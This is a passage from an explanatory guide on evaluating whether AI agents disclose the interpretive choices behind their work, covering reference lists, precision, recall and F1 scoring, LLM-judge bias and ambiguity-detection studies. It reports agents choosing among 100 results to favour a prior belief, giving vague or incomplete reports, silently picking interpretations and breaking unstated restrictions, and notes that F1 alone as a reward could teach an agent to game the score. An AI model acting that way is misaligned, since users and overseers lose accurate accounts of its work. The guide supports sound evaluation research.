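With that many analyses, the researchers could also estimate how much each choice mattered. Measuring immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country (the stock) multiplied the odds of a positive conclusion by 0.11, while measuring it by the number arriving (the flow) multiplied them by 5.3. An evaluator with such figures can put the choice of measure at the top of her list and leave out choices that hardly affect the result.

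The logs also show which of its 100 models each agent chose to report. In every domain, agents with a prior belief picked results closer to that belief than their average result in the last round was. The code for the chosen model may look ordinary, so a reader would need the log to learn that the agent had 99 other results to choose from.

### Turning hundreds of runs into a list

Agents describe the same action in different words, so someone has to work out which differences in wording reflect different actions. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a method for this and applies it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the football data, together with 19 analyses by human teams.

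A language model first extracts decisions from each script and links them to the lines of code that carry them out. It then merges different descriptions of the same action and groups the alternatives that answer the same question. Two actions count as alternatives if one competent analyst couldn't do both in a single script. For the customer export, the calendar quarter and the fiscal quarter are alternatives because an agent can't use both as the period for one export. Adding a revenue column belongs to a separate question, since an agent can do that and also use the calendar quarter.

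The new map contained 317 decision points with 777 options and cost $804 to produce. Bertran and colleagues had used a checklist of decisions written in advance, which had no counterpart for 60% of the decision points that analyses in the new map reached most often. Evaluators who write their own checklist for a new task will probably miss many decision points too.

The map isn't fully stable, however. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping stage on identical input, the number of decision points varied from about 281 to 317, with most of the variation in points that few analyses reached. All 40 points reached by more than ten analyses reappeared when the researchers rebuilt the map from scratch. Human reviewers also found that some points combined two decisions, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. The common entries are a good start for a reference list,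 but a person should check the rare ones.

Balaji and colleagues calculate an effective number of options for each decision point to find where analysts really split. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … are the shares of analyses that took each option, the effective number is 1/(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …). A 60–40 split between calendar and fiscal quarters gives 1/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9, while a 95–5 split gives only 1.1. They call a point pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and its effective number exceeds 1.5. Only 17 of the 317 points qualified.

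The researchers also compared the scripts with the agents' written reports. A reader using the reports alone could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the code, so an evaluator shouldn't build her list from them. A model given both the code and the report classed only 7% to 9% of the decisions as entirely unstated. But this rate roughly doubled when the researchers used Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus as the reading model, and they haven't established which model's reading is more accurate.

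### When every agent agrees

Comparing runs can reveal a choice only if at least one agent chose differently. A UT Austin programming-course exercise, *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, shows how such a comparison can fail. Six agents wrote a rate limiter, a program that stops clients from making too many requests. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time up to a maximum, and each request uses some of them. The specification left out what should happen when a request would use an unusual number of tokens.

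All six programs accepted a request that cost zero tokens, although the intended behaviour was to reject it. Five accepted a cost of minus one, and in four of the programs this pushed the client's balance above the maximum. When a request cost more than the maximum balance, five programs told the client to try again later, even though the request could never succeed. An evaluator looking for disagreements between the programs would have noticed the negative and oversized costs but missed the zero cost, because all six programs handled it the same way.

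The course materials attribute the agreement to shared conventions. That is plausible, especially because five of the six agents were Claude models. But the specification also contained the rule "If tokens >= cost, allow and subtract cost". A token balance is ordinarily at least zero, so the rule, taken literally, requires accepting a request whose cost is zero. On that reading, the agents followed their instructions and the mistake was in the specification. Running the same six agents again can't show which explanation is right. The evaluator would have to ask informed readers whether the specification also permits rejecting the request.

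Other results give better evidence of shared defaults. In the coin-flip trial, runs of the agent with no assigned preference showed 91% agreement. Miao and colleagues found that agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical average results in the first round and diverged only as they explored further. An agent that does a task once, with no reason to explore, is in much the same position as those agents in their first round.

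Agents may also never try some of the options that people use. Only about 80% of the human analyses of the immigration question used methods that appeared anywhere in the agents' logs. Bertran and colleagues warn that models may inherit blind spots from their training data. Using models from different developers should help, but if those models learned the same conventions from similar data, the evaluator will still need human readers or human-made solutions for comparison.

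### Removing one clause

The evaluator can also test whether part of the request affects the agent's behavior by deleting that part and running the task again. Suppose the manager's request includes two more clauses, "use UTC for all timestamps" and "sort by surname". The evaluator runs the full request 100 times, then 100 times without the UTC clause and 100 times without the sorting clause.

| Clause | Agent does it with the clause | Agent does it without the clause | Difference |
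|---|---|---|---|
| Use UTC | 98 of 100 runs | 95 of 100 runs | 3 points |
| Sort by surname | 97 of 100 runs | 8 of 100 runs | 89 points |

Only the sorting clause had a large effect on what the agent did. The agent nearly always used UTC anyway, and with 100 runs per version, a difference of 3 points could easily be chance (approximate 95% interval −2 to 8 points). The interval for the sorting clause is 83 to 95 points.

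When the clauses are present, the agent shouldn't mark either action, because the manager asked for both. But if the evaluator removes the UTC clause and nothing in the context settles the time zone, using UTC is an interpretive choice in all 95 runs that use it. The evaluator knows that the request didn't require UTC because she deleted the clause herself, but someone who saw only the runs might infer from the near-unanimity that it did. Clause removal complements planting because it creates a known gap and also measures how strongly the agent favours one way of filling it.

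The percentages describe how the agent generally behaves, not why it acted as it did in a particular run. If the sorting clause never discourages an agent from sorting by surname, the clause accounts for about 89 of the 97 sorted files. The agent would have sorted the other eight or so by surname anyway, but the comparison can't identify which eight.

The typical error comes from overlapping instructions. If the company's standing rules also require UTC, deleting the clause from the manager's message will change nothing, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the agent ignores instructions about time zones. She has to delete both instructions together to see their effect. Testing 20 clauses one at a time, with 100 runs per version, takes 2,100 runs, including 100 of the full request, or about $3,500 at Miao and colleagues' $1.68 per run. Testing all 190 pairs as well would add about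 $32,000, so it makes sense to delete pairs only where the instructions visibly overlap.

When the request leaves out a detail, the evaluator has no instruction to delete but can add one. Bertran and colleagues did something similar with the football data. They gave AI agents one human team's written method and allowed them to depart from it where they thought this was justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so whatever the team had left unwritten made little difference. If the estimates had stayed widely spread, the researchers could have added more details one at a time to find out which mattered. For the customer export, the evaluator could specify the calendar quarter in one version of the request and the fiscal quarter in another, then check whether the two files differ.

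### From the task to a particular run

Most of these methods find points that a request leaves open, but a reference list has to cover what one agent did in one run. If 20 agents split between the calendar and fiscal quarters, the period is a candidate for the list, but the evaluator has to check the log of the run being scored. If that agent asked the manager which quarter to use and followed the answer, it made no choice of its own to mark.

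For the customer export, the evaluator could plant one or two gaps in the request, run agents from several developers, and have a model compare their logs with the request to find other choices it may have left open. People who know the company would then decide which of these the instructions and context did leave open. They should finish this before reading the agent's final report. If they then add only the valid choices that the agent mentions, the list will favour the agent, because choices that both they and the agent overlooked will still be missing.

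Two readers working separately can estimate how many choices they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 choices in a run and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reader has found two-thirds of the first reader's choices. If the second reader has also found two-thirds of all the choices in the run, there are about 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15 in total. Together they have found 14, so they have probably missed about one. This assumes that the readers miss choices independently. Two copies of the same model will tend to miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low.

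## Scoring the report against the known choices

With a finished reference list, an evaluator can score an agent's final report by matching its marks to the list and counting. She first has to decide what to count, and some of those decisions can change which of two agents looks better, so she should make them before she sees any scores.

### What counts as a match

It works better to count each decision once, however many tool calls carry it out. An agent may decide to use the calendar quarter and apply that decision in three queries, and in one of them it may also decide which customers count as active. Counting tool calls would count the choice of quarter three times and treat the two choices in the shared query as one.

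A mark should match an entry on the list only if it identifies the same decision and correctly names the option the agent took. "I made some assumptions about dates" doesn't pass, because the manager still can't tell which quarter the file covers. Such vagueness is common. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what a model could learn about coding agents' runs from the agents' reports with what it could learn from the full record. Two people who examined a sample of what the reports had failed to convey attributed 55% and 59% of it to things the reports mentioned in too little detail, more than they attributed to outright omissions.

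If a mark lists the fiscal quarter but the log shows that the agent used the calendar quarter, the mark is wrong. The evaluator should record such cases separately from false alarms, because the agent did find a point the instructions left open.

Each entry on the list should earn credit only once. Otherwise, an agent could describe its choice of quarter in three ways and appear to have found three choices. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same rule to score AI reviewers against planted errors.

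Scores also depend on how strict the matching is, as they did under Wu's loose and strict rules. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of models that grade translations, tried three definitions of a match. All three supported the same broad conclusion, but the exact ranking of the systems changed with the definition. If two agents score close together, the evaluator should check whether their order stays the same under a second reasonable rule.

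### One run, scored

Suppose a run contains 50 actions, and 10 of them each rested on one interpretive choice. The agent makes 8 marks, and 6 of them are right.

| | Rested on a choice | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Not marked | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Four scores follow from this table:

- **Precision** is the share of marks that are right: 6/8, or 0.75.
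- **Recall** is the share of real choices that the agent marked: 6/10, or 0.60.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of the other actions that the agent wrongly marked: 2/40, or 0.05.
- **F1** combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which gives 0.67.

The manager can use precision to judge how far to trust a mark, and recall to judge how far to trust the absence of one. The false-alarm rate is easy to misread, because a quarter of the agent's marks are wrong even though the rate is only 5 percent. In a run with the same ten choices and 1,000 routine actions, the same rate would produce 50 false marks alongside the 6 correct ones.

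Precision and recall are worth reporting alongside F1 because agents fail in different ways. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help when a task has gaps or contradictions that they can't resolve themselves. On database tasks, about 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions and about 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's were relevant, but Claude's questions covered 61% of the gaps and contradictions, while GPT-5.3-Codex's covered only 14%.

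### The agent that marks everything

An agent that marks all 50 actions has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. The simple average of the two is 0.60, not far below the more careful agent's 0.675. F1 stays closer to the lower of the two numbers, so the agent that marks everything scores only 0.33. Trinh and colleagues chose F1 for this reason. With F1, an agent that finds four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%.

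This protection weakens when choices are common. If 25 of the 50 actions rested on choices, marking everything would give a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, the same as the careful agent's score in the original run. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier that can't tell cases apart maximizes its expected F1 by labelling all of them positive. In the original run, an agent with no idea which actions were choices would have an expected F1 of 0.29 if it marked a random half of the actions and 0.33 if it marked them all. A developer who used F1 alone as a training reward could therefore teach such an agent to mark everything.

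The evaluator can report the F1 score an agent would get by marking every action on the same tasks. If *b* is the share of actions that rested on choices, that score is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). An agent that barely beats it has shown little ability to tell which actions rested on choices, even if its F1 is high.

### When some choices matter more

The scores so far give equal weight to the mailing list and the column order. Suppose two of the ten choices are serious and eight are minor, and the evaluator gives each serious choice a weight of 5 and each minor one a weight of 1, for a total of 18. If the six choices the agent marked are all minor, its weighted recall is 6/18, or 0.33. If they include both serious ones, it is 14/18, or 0.78. Ordinary recall is 0.60 in both cases.

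An agent that marks only the two grave choices has an ordinary recall of 0.20 but a weighted recall of 10/18, or 0.56, so on weighted recall it beats the agent that marked six light ones. If grave choices had a weight of 3, the two agents would tie, and at any lower weight the agent with six light marks would win.

No theory determines how much weight each kind of mistake should get. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), an evaluation of automated code review, gives critical findings a weight of 4, high-severity ones 2, medium ones 1 and low ones 0.5. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) fixed the weight of minor translation errors at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones. The evaluator should choose weights based on how much harm each mistake is likely to do.

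She should also report recall on the grave choices separately, which needs no weights. This can reveal a pattern that is lost in the overall figure. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found 44% of the concerns human reviewers had raised about research papers, but 68% of those that remained decisive in the rejected papers. An agent could do the opposite, marking many of the light choices but few of the grave ones.

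### When the list is incomplete

All these figures assume that the reference list is complete. Suppose one of the agent's two false marks turns out to be correct, because the evaluator had overlooked a decision to merge customers who share an email address. Then 7 of the 8 marks are correct and the run contains 11 choices, so precision rises to 7/8 (0.88) and recall to 7/11 (0.64). But she found the extra choice only because the agent had marked it. If she searched the whole log again and found three more choices that the agent hadn't marked, recall would fall to 7/14 (0.50).

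Researchers who test automated reviewers have the same problem, and some report only recall. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) omits precision for code review because a comment that matches no listed issue may still raise a valid concern. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) does the same for research papers with planted errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) scores the detection of known defects separately from the usefulness of all the comments.

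Reporting only recall would be a poor way to handle marks that match no known choice, because an agent that marked every action would get a perfect score. The evaluator can instead have informed readers judge whether each of those marked actions rested on interpretation. To keep the agent's wording from swaying them, she can describe each action neutrally and mix in actions the agent didn't mark. The readers then don't know which actions the agent marked, and they may find choices it missed.

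### Letting a language model do the matching

Matching thousands of marks by hand is slow, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge. Its errors don't simply average out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the bias with two probabilities: *q*₁, that the judge accepts an answer people consider correct, and *q*₀, that it rejects one they consider incorrect. If the true precision of the marks is *θ*, the judge's estimate will average *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

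In their example, *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7. The judge's errors would then make an agent with a true precision of 0.50 appear to have 0.60, and one with 0.90 appear to have 0.84. At 0.75, the precision in the worked run, the errors happen to cancel out.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the bias. If the judge's raw score is *p*, the corrected estimate is (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), which turns 0.60 back into 0.50. Estimating *q*₀ and *q*₁ requires marks that people have also judged. With these error rates and a raw score of 0.30, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-labelled cases to get a 95% interval narrower than 0.1.

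Comparing two agents is riskier because the judge may make different errors on each, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. For example, it might be more lenient towards an agent whose marks are vague but fluent. The evaluator should therefore check a sample from each agent.

Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of the 84 confident errors made by a separate automated judge. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) warns that agreement between judges can't reveal blind spots they share with the tools they grade. Human checks are therefore essential. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that one model that checked agents' claims against their logs agreed with human coding only 56% of the time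 and erred mostly in the agents' favour.

### How many choices are enough?

Even with perfect matching, 6 out of 10 is weak evidence of the agent's underlying recall. The 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, so the agent may usually report anywhere from about a third to four-fifths of its choices.

This is a Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The usual method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when the proportion is near 0 or 1. If an agent marks 10 choices out of 10, that method gives an interval of zero width, as though the agent could never miss one. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0.72 to 1.

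To estimate a recall of 0.60 to within about 0.05 either way, the evaluator would need roughly 370 independent choices. But choices within one task aren't independent, because an agent that writes a one-sentence report misses all of them, while one that adds a list of assumptions may report most of them.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to account for this. If the choices within each task always succeeded or failed together, 100 choices, ten from each of ten tasks, would give only as much information as ten independent choices. With a correlation of 0.3 between choices in the same task, they would give as much as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller's adjustment tripled the standard error.

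Adding tasks is better than planting more gaps in each task's instructions. Xu and colleagues asked 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, and calculated their main confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single questions. With only a few tasks, even methods that adjust for this grouping can be unreliable, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods instead.

Repeating each task also reduces the variance, but only to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, running every task twice removes a third of the variance and running it four times removes half. No number of repeats in that example can remove more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which tasks the evaluator picked. Each repeat needs its own reference list, since the agent may make different choices.

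The evaluator then has to combine the scores from different runs. If an agent marks the only choice in one run and one of nine in another, its average recall is 0.56, but its recall over all ten choices is 0.20. Precision is undefined for runs without any marks. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which scores agents' questions to customers, averages each measure over the runs where it is defined. Under this method, an agent whose only mark in ten runs was correct would have perfect precision, so the evaluator should also report how many runs had no marks.

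### How reliable is reliable enough?

How reliable the report must be depends on what happens when a choice goes unmarked. A manager who checks the spreadsheet anyway may find a recall of 0.60 useful, provided most of the marks are right. A company that lets agents email customer data without review needs them to mark nearly every grave choice, and can accept more false marks to achieve that. Such high recall is hard to demonstrate, because to be 95% confident that an agent marks at least 95% of its grave choices, an evaluator would need 59 of them from separate tasks, with no misses.

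Someone who repeats a task also needs consistent reports. If an agent marks the choice of mailing list in 90% of runs, it has only about a 66% chance of marking it in all four quarterly exports. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes an agent's average success rate from the share of tasks it completes on every attempt.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. An agent that never marks the mailing list would be perfectly consistent by this measure, so the score is meaningful only alongside recall. They also keep safety violations out of their overall score, because an average can hide the catastrophic actions of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Unmarked grave choices should likewise be reported separately from the overall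 score.

The reader's time also limits how many marks a report can usefully include. If the manager can check four marks a minute, eight marks take her two minutes and fifty take more than twelve. Real reports are much shorter. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims.

An evaluator can apply this limit in the test by allowing, say, eight marks per report and measuring the weighted recall of those marks. In the worked run, the best possible report would mark both grave choices and six light ones, for a weighted recall of 16/18, or 0.89. An agent that can tell which choices matter would therefore lose little weighted recall.

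## Testing whether the agent notices that an instruction is open

An agent can't mark a gap it has never noticed, though it may notice only when it rereads the request at the end.

Noticing is hard to test because an evaluator sees only what the agent does next. An agent that notices the manager could mean either kind of quarter may ask her which one, state which one it assumed, or silently pick one. In the last case, it looks just like an agent that noticed nothing. An agent that asks a question before every task may do so out of habit, so the evaluator needs an open and a complete version of each instruction, as with planted gaps. An agent that asks only about the open versions can tell the two apart. If the agent never asks, the evaluator still doesn't know whether it noticed.

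Carrying on with a task doesn't show that the agent found the instruction clear, either. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx", left everything else in place, including the earlier steps and the available actions, and let models either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, still took an ordinary action in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science lab and 94.6% in a simulated shop. The model can hardly have found "xxxx" clear, though carrying on was more reasonable because some of the earlier steps suggested what to do next.

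### Asking the model for a verdict

The simplest test is to show a model an instruction and ask whether it is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) did this with ten models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5. The questions came from AmbigQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films have different answers. Of the 1,000 questions used, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear.

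Eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but six of the ten also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. The difference between these two rates shows better than the first rate alone whether a model can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Difference |
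|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 points |

GPT-4o has the highest recognition rate of all ten models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better at separating ambiguous questions from clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely separates them. Some of the false alarms may come from the test itself, because AmbigQA counts a question as clear if it has one reading given a set of Wikipedia passages, which the models hadn't seen. When Su and Cardie supplied the passages, GPT-4o called only 35.8% of the clear questions ambiguous, though it also recognised fewer of the ambiguous ones (62.4%).

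The researchers then gave the models the same questions and simply asked for answers. Most models answered in over 95% of cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it also did so on 5.4% of the clear ones. None of the other nine asked on more than 2.3% of the ambiguous questions. When the researchers supplied the passages, eight of the ten models asked less often and the other two asked just as often as before.

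Su and Cardie conclude that models detect the ambiguity but don't show it. That fits GPT-4.1 reasonably well, but not Qwen2.5-14B, which detected very little of the ambiguity. The judging prompt also defined ambiguity and asked for a list of possible interpretations, so it may have led models to detect ambiguity they would otherwise have missed.

The test can't show how often the models stated an assumption, because a second model sorted the responses only into refusals, clarifying questions and answers. A reply that began "In the 1982 film" would have counted as a plain answer. The sorting also wasn't very accurate. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused, and asked for clarification on 0.3%, yet the sorting model classed only 91.7% of its responses as answers with no refusal or question. The other three figures imply that this one should have been at least 99%.

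When the models recognised an ambiguity, they were more likely than people to explain it as two things sharing a name, and much less likely to attribute it to unclear scope. Agents' tasks often involve unclear scope, such as which customers count as active. All ten models are now old, so someone needs to repeat the test on current ones.

### Asking questions as a sign of noticing

Researchers usually infer whether an agent has noticed an open instruction from whether it asks a question. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o kept the technical terms but removed much of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered questions using only the full description.

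Each agent received either the full or the shortened description and could ask questions. A neutral prompt told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear. Other prompts encouraged questions more, and the strongest told the agent that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

| Model | Neutral prompt, shortened | Neutral prompt, full | Strong prompt, shortened | Strong prompt, full |
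|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at distinguishing complete task descriptions from incomplete ones, with 89% accuracy under the strong prompt. Llama asked many questions, but hardly more often when information was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues count as a 100% miss rate, though it may have noticed every gap and guessed instead of asking.

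The two Sonnet 4 results suggest that counting an agent's questions underestimates how often it notices a gap. The model asked about far fewer of the shortened descriptions under the neutral prompt, though they were no clearer. Either it noticed more gaps than it asked about, or it looked for them only when the prompt stressed asking questions. The test also counts only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that explores the code before asking may appear to have missed the gap.

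However, the shortened descriptions were obviously vague. Real incomplete reports contain more code, error messages and stray remarks, so a model that can recognize a description stripped of its details may still miss that a long, detailed report lacks one requirement.

In a separate experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. This improved performance on the shortened descriptions by up to 74% compared with working without answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the full descriptions. The missing information clearly helped, but because the agents had to ask, the gain doesn't show that they would have noticed they needed it.

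### How rephrasing can erase an ambiguity

An evaluator can also look for ambiguity by measuring how much a model's answers vary, without relying on the model's verdict or its questions. Answers should vary more when a question has two readings. In a common method, a language model rephrases the question in several ways, and the evaluator collects answers to each version and treats disagreement as a sign of ambiguity.

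*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that rephrasing can hide an ambiguity, because a model has to understand a question to rephrase it and may settle on one reading as it does so. Suppose a model rewords the manager's request as "Export customers who ordered between July and September". Every agent that receives the new version will use those dates, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the original was clear.

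They instead make small edits by fixed rules that don't require understanding the question. A program replaces a word with a dictionary synonym, expands "Who's" to "Who is", or puts "Hey so" at the start. It then pools the answers to the original and edited questions and calculates how much the answers disagree.

The researchers report the probability that a random ambiguous question gets a higher score than a random clear one, so 0.5 is chance. With three open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the rule-based edits averaged 0.62 to 0.64 on text and image questions. Asking the models whether a question was ambiguous gave 0.50 to 0.55 on the text questions. In one test on images, using a model's paraphrases instead of the researchers' edits lowered this probability from 0.708 to 0.637. With the paraphrases, the answers to ambiguous questions disagreed less than they did with no rewording,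 so the paraphrases had probably removed some of the ambiguity.

A score of 0.64 is still weak. In a test with Gemma 3 27B, the method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous image questions. Nearly all of the missed questions left open which object they referred to, and the model often chose the most prominent object every time it answered. The method also wrongly flagged 46 clear questions as ambiguous. Of these, 22 involved counting, where the answers may vary because the model counts badly.

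Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show that an agent had noticed the instruction was open. An agent might use the calendar quarter in five runs and the fiscal quarter in five others without ever considering the alternative. Chen and colleagues' method is therefore more useful for finding gaps in instructions than for testing whether the agent is aware of them.

### Signs of ambiguity inside the model

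Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for information that doesn't appear in its output. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers the model computes while processing an instruction and predicts whether the instruction is ambiguous.

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three small open models to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The probes were 91% to 95% accurate on AmbigQA questions, and a few neurons, sometimes only one, carried most of the signal. Changing the activity of these neurons also made the models more likely to decline or ask for clarification instead of answering. But the researchers derived the change partly from questions on which the model had already declined or asked, so it may make the models more cautious in general rather than more sensitive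 to ambiguity. The clear questions also contained details, such as times and places, that the ambiguous ones lacked, and the probes may have learned to detect those.

The results are much weaker for instructions to an agent. In the Japanese conference paper *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析*, Kaide and Inoue (2026) gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models instructions for building with coloured blocks. Some were ambiguous, such as "put the green block on top" when there are several things to put it on. The researchers compared what the models wrote with what a probe could detect in the models' internal states. The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for clear and ambiguous instructions, with chance at about 0.5.

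The models' output scored at most 0.51 when the prompt gave no hint that instructions might be ambiguous, and up to 0.627 when it did. The best probe scored 0.659. Asking for written reasoning raised one model's success on clear instructions from 24% to 51% but lowered its probe score from 0.651 to 0.608. When the prompt included worked examples, reasoning raised the probe score only from 0.648 to 0.659. The reasoning apparently helped the model plan the building without making the ambiguity much easier to detect.

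Kaide (2026) concludes in his master's thesis on the same experiments, *Instruction Ambiguity in LLM Agents*, that the models hold information about ambiguity that is lost or suppressed before it reaches the output. The evidence is modest. With a hint and worked examples, Qwen3-14B's output scored 0.624 and its probe 0.625. The smallest Qwen model had a larger gap (0.511 for the output, 0.606 for the probe), but its probe was trained on thousands of labelled instructions, and the researchers report only the best layer and position. Kaide and Inoue also warn that the probes may rely on shortcuts and that the results are only correlations.

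A probe for ambiguity may also miss underspecification. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) tested this with invented words. When an added word settled which of two meanings applied, the models' internal activity changed, especially in the middle layers. Adding a word that made a general term more specific had no clear effect. That may be because the general and specific words were too similar for the method to separate, or because models can leave a general term unspecified and carry on. If the second explanation is right, a probe might detect that "last quarter" has two meanings but miss that the manager never said which columns she wanted.

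### Noticing without telling the user

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating what newer agents notice from what they report. It tested five agents on 112 data-science tasks that lacked a necessary detail. It was unclear what to predict in 51 tasks and how the prediction would be scored in the other 61.

One of the original tasks was to forecast hourly bike rentals, recorded in a column called "count". The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added an artificial but equally plausible column called "val_2", and told the agents to "predict value". The agents could not ask questions in this condition, but they could still flag the ambiguity in their final reports.

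Across the 51 tasks, the agents used the wrong column for training in 39% to 63% of runs. A language model checked whether each agent acknowledged the ambiguity in its reasoning or code, and separately whether its final report presented the choice as something the user could correct. The last column of the table comes from a different set of runs, in which the agent could ask one question but the prompt included a warning against asking unnecessarily.

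| Model | Named the ambiguity while working | Only hinted at it | Invited correction in the final report | Asked when it could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 25% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 46% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 28% | 4% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 44% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 52% | 0% | 51% |

Gemini 3 Flash named the problem in nearly two-thirds of its runs but never invited the user to correct its choice. It named the target it had used in 75% of its final reports. This is useful, but it doesn't show the reader that there was an alternative. On the bike task, it interpreted the two columns as rentals by casual and registered users and added them to make a third target, which the user hadn't requested.

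On the tasks with no scoring rule, no agent acknowledged the gap in more than 9% of runs, and none invited correction. Stoisser and colleagues interpret this as a failure to notice the gap. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never mentioned the gap when it couldn't ask questions, asked one on 70% of these tasks when it could, and on none of the complete versions. It could evidently recognise the missing rule, but either didn't look for it unprompted or didn't write down what it had noticed. GPT-5.4, given the same prompt, asked on none of these tasks. Without the prompt's warning about unnecessary questions, it asked on all of them, but also on 87% of the complete versions.

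An evaluator should therefore test agents both with and without asking them to look for gaps in the instructions. If an agent finds gaps only when asked, it can notice them but doesn't do so by default. If it can't find them even when asked, reminding it to report its assumptions is unlikely to help much.

She also can't tell whether an agent noticed that an instruction was open by checking whether it finished the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks with blurred or missing information. Blurring or removing restrictions on what the agent could do lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the original restrictions fell by 73 points. Some of those agents had no way to know about the rule they broke. Others were given a vaguely worded restriction, and completing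 the task doesn't show whether they noticed it was vague.

### Gaps that appear during the work

An instruction such as "Send it to the sales team" can seem clear until the agent searches the company directory and finds two mailing lists. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on instructions like this, such as a request to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations are in that name. They varied what the search tool returned and measured how often agents went ahead without asking. The newest models in the test were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

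| Search result | 36 earlier agents went ahead | Newest models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Only one reservation exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist, but the tool shows one and gives no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The tool shows one and reports a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| The tool lists both | 20% | 0% |

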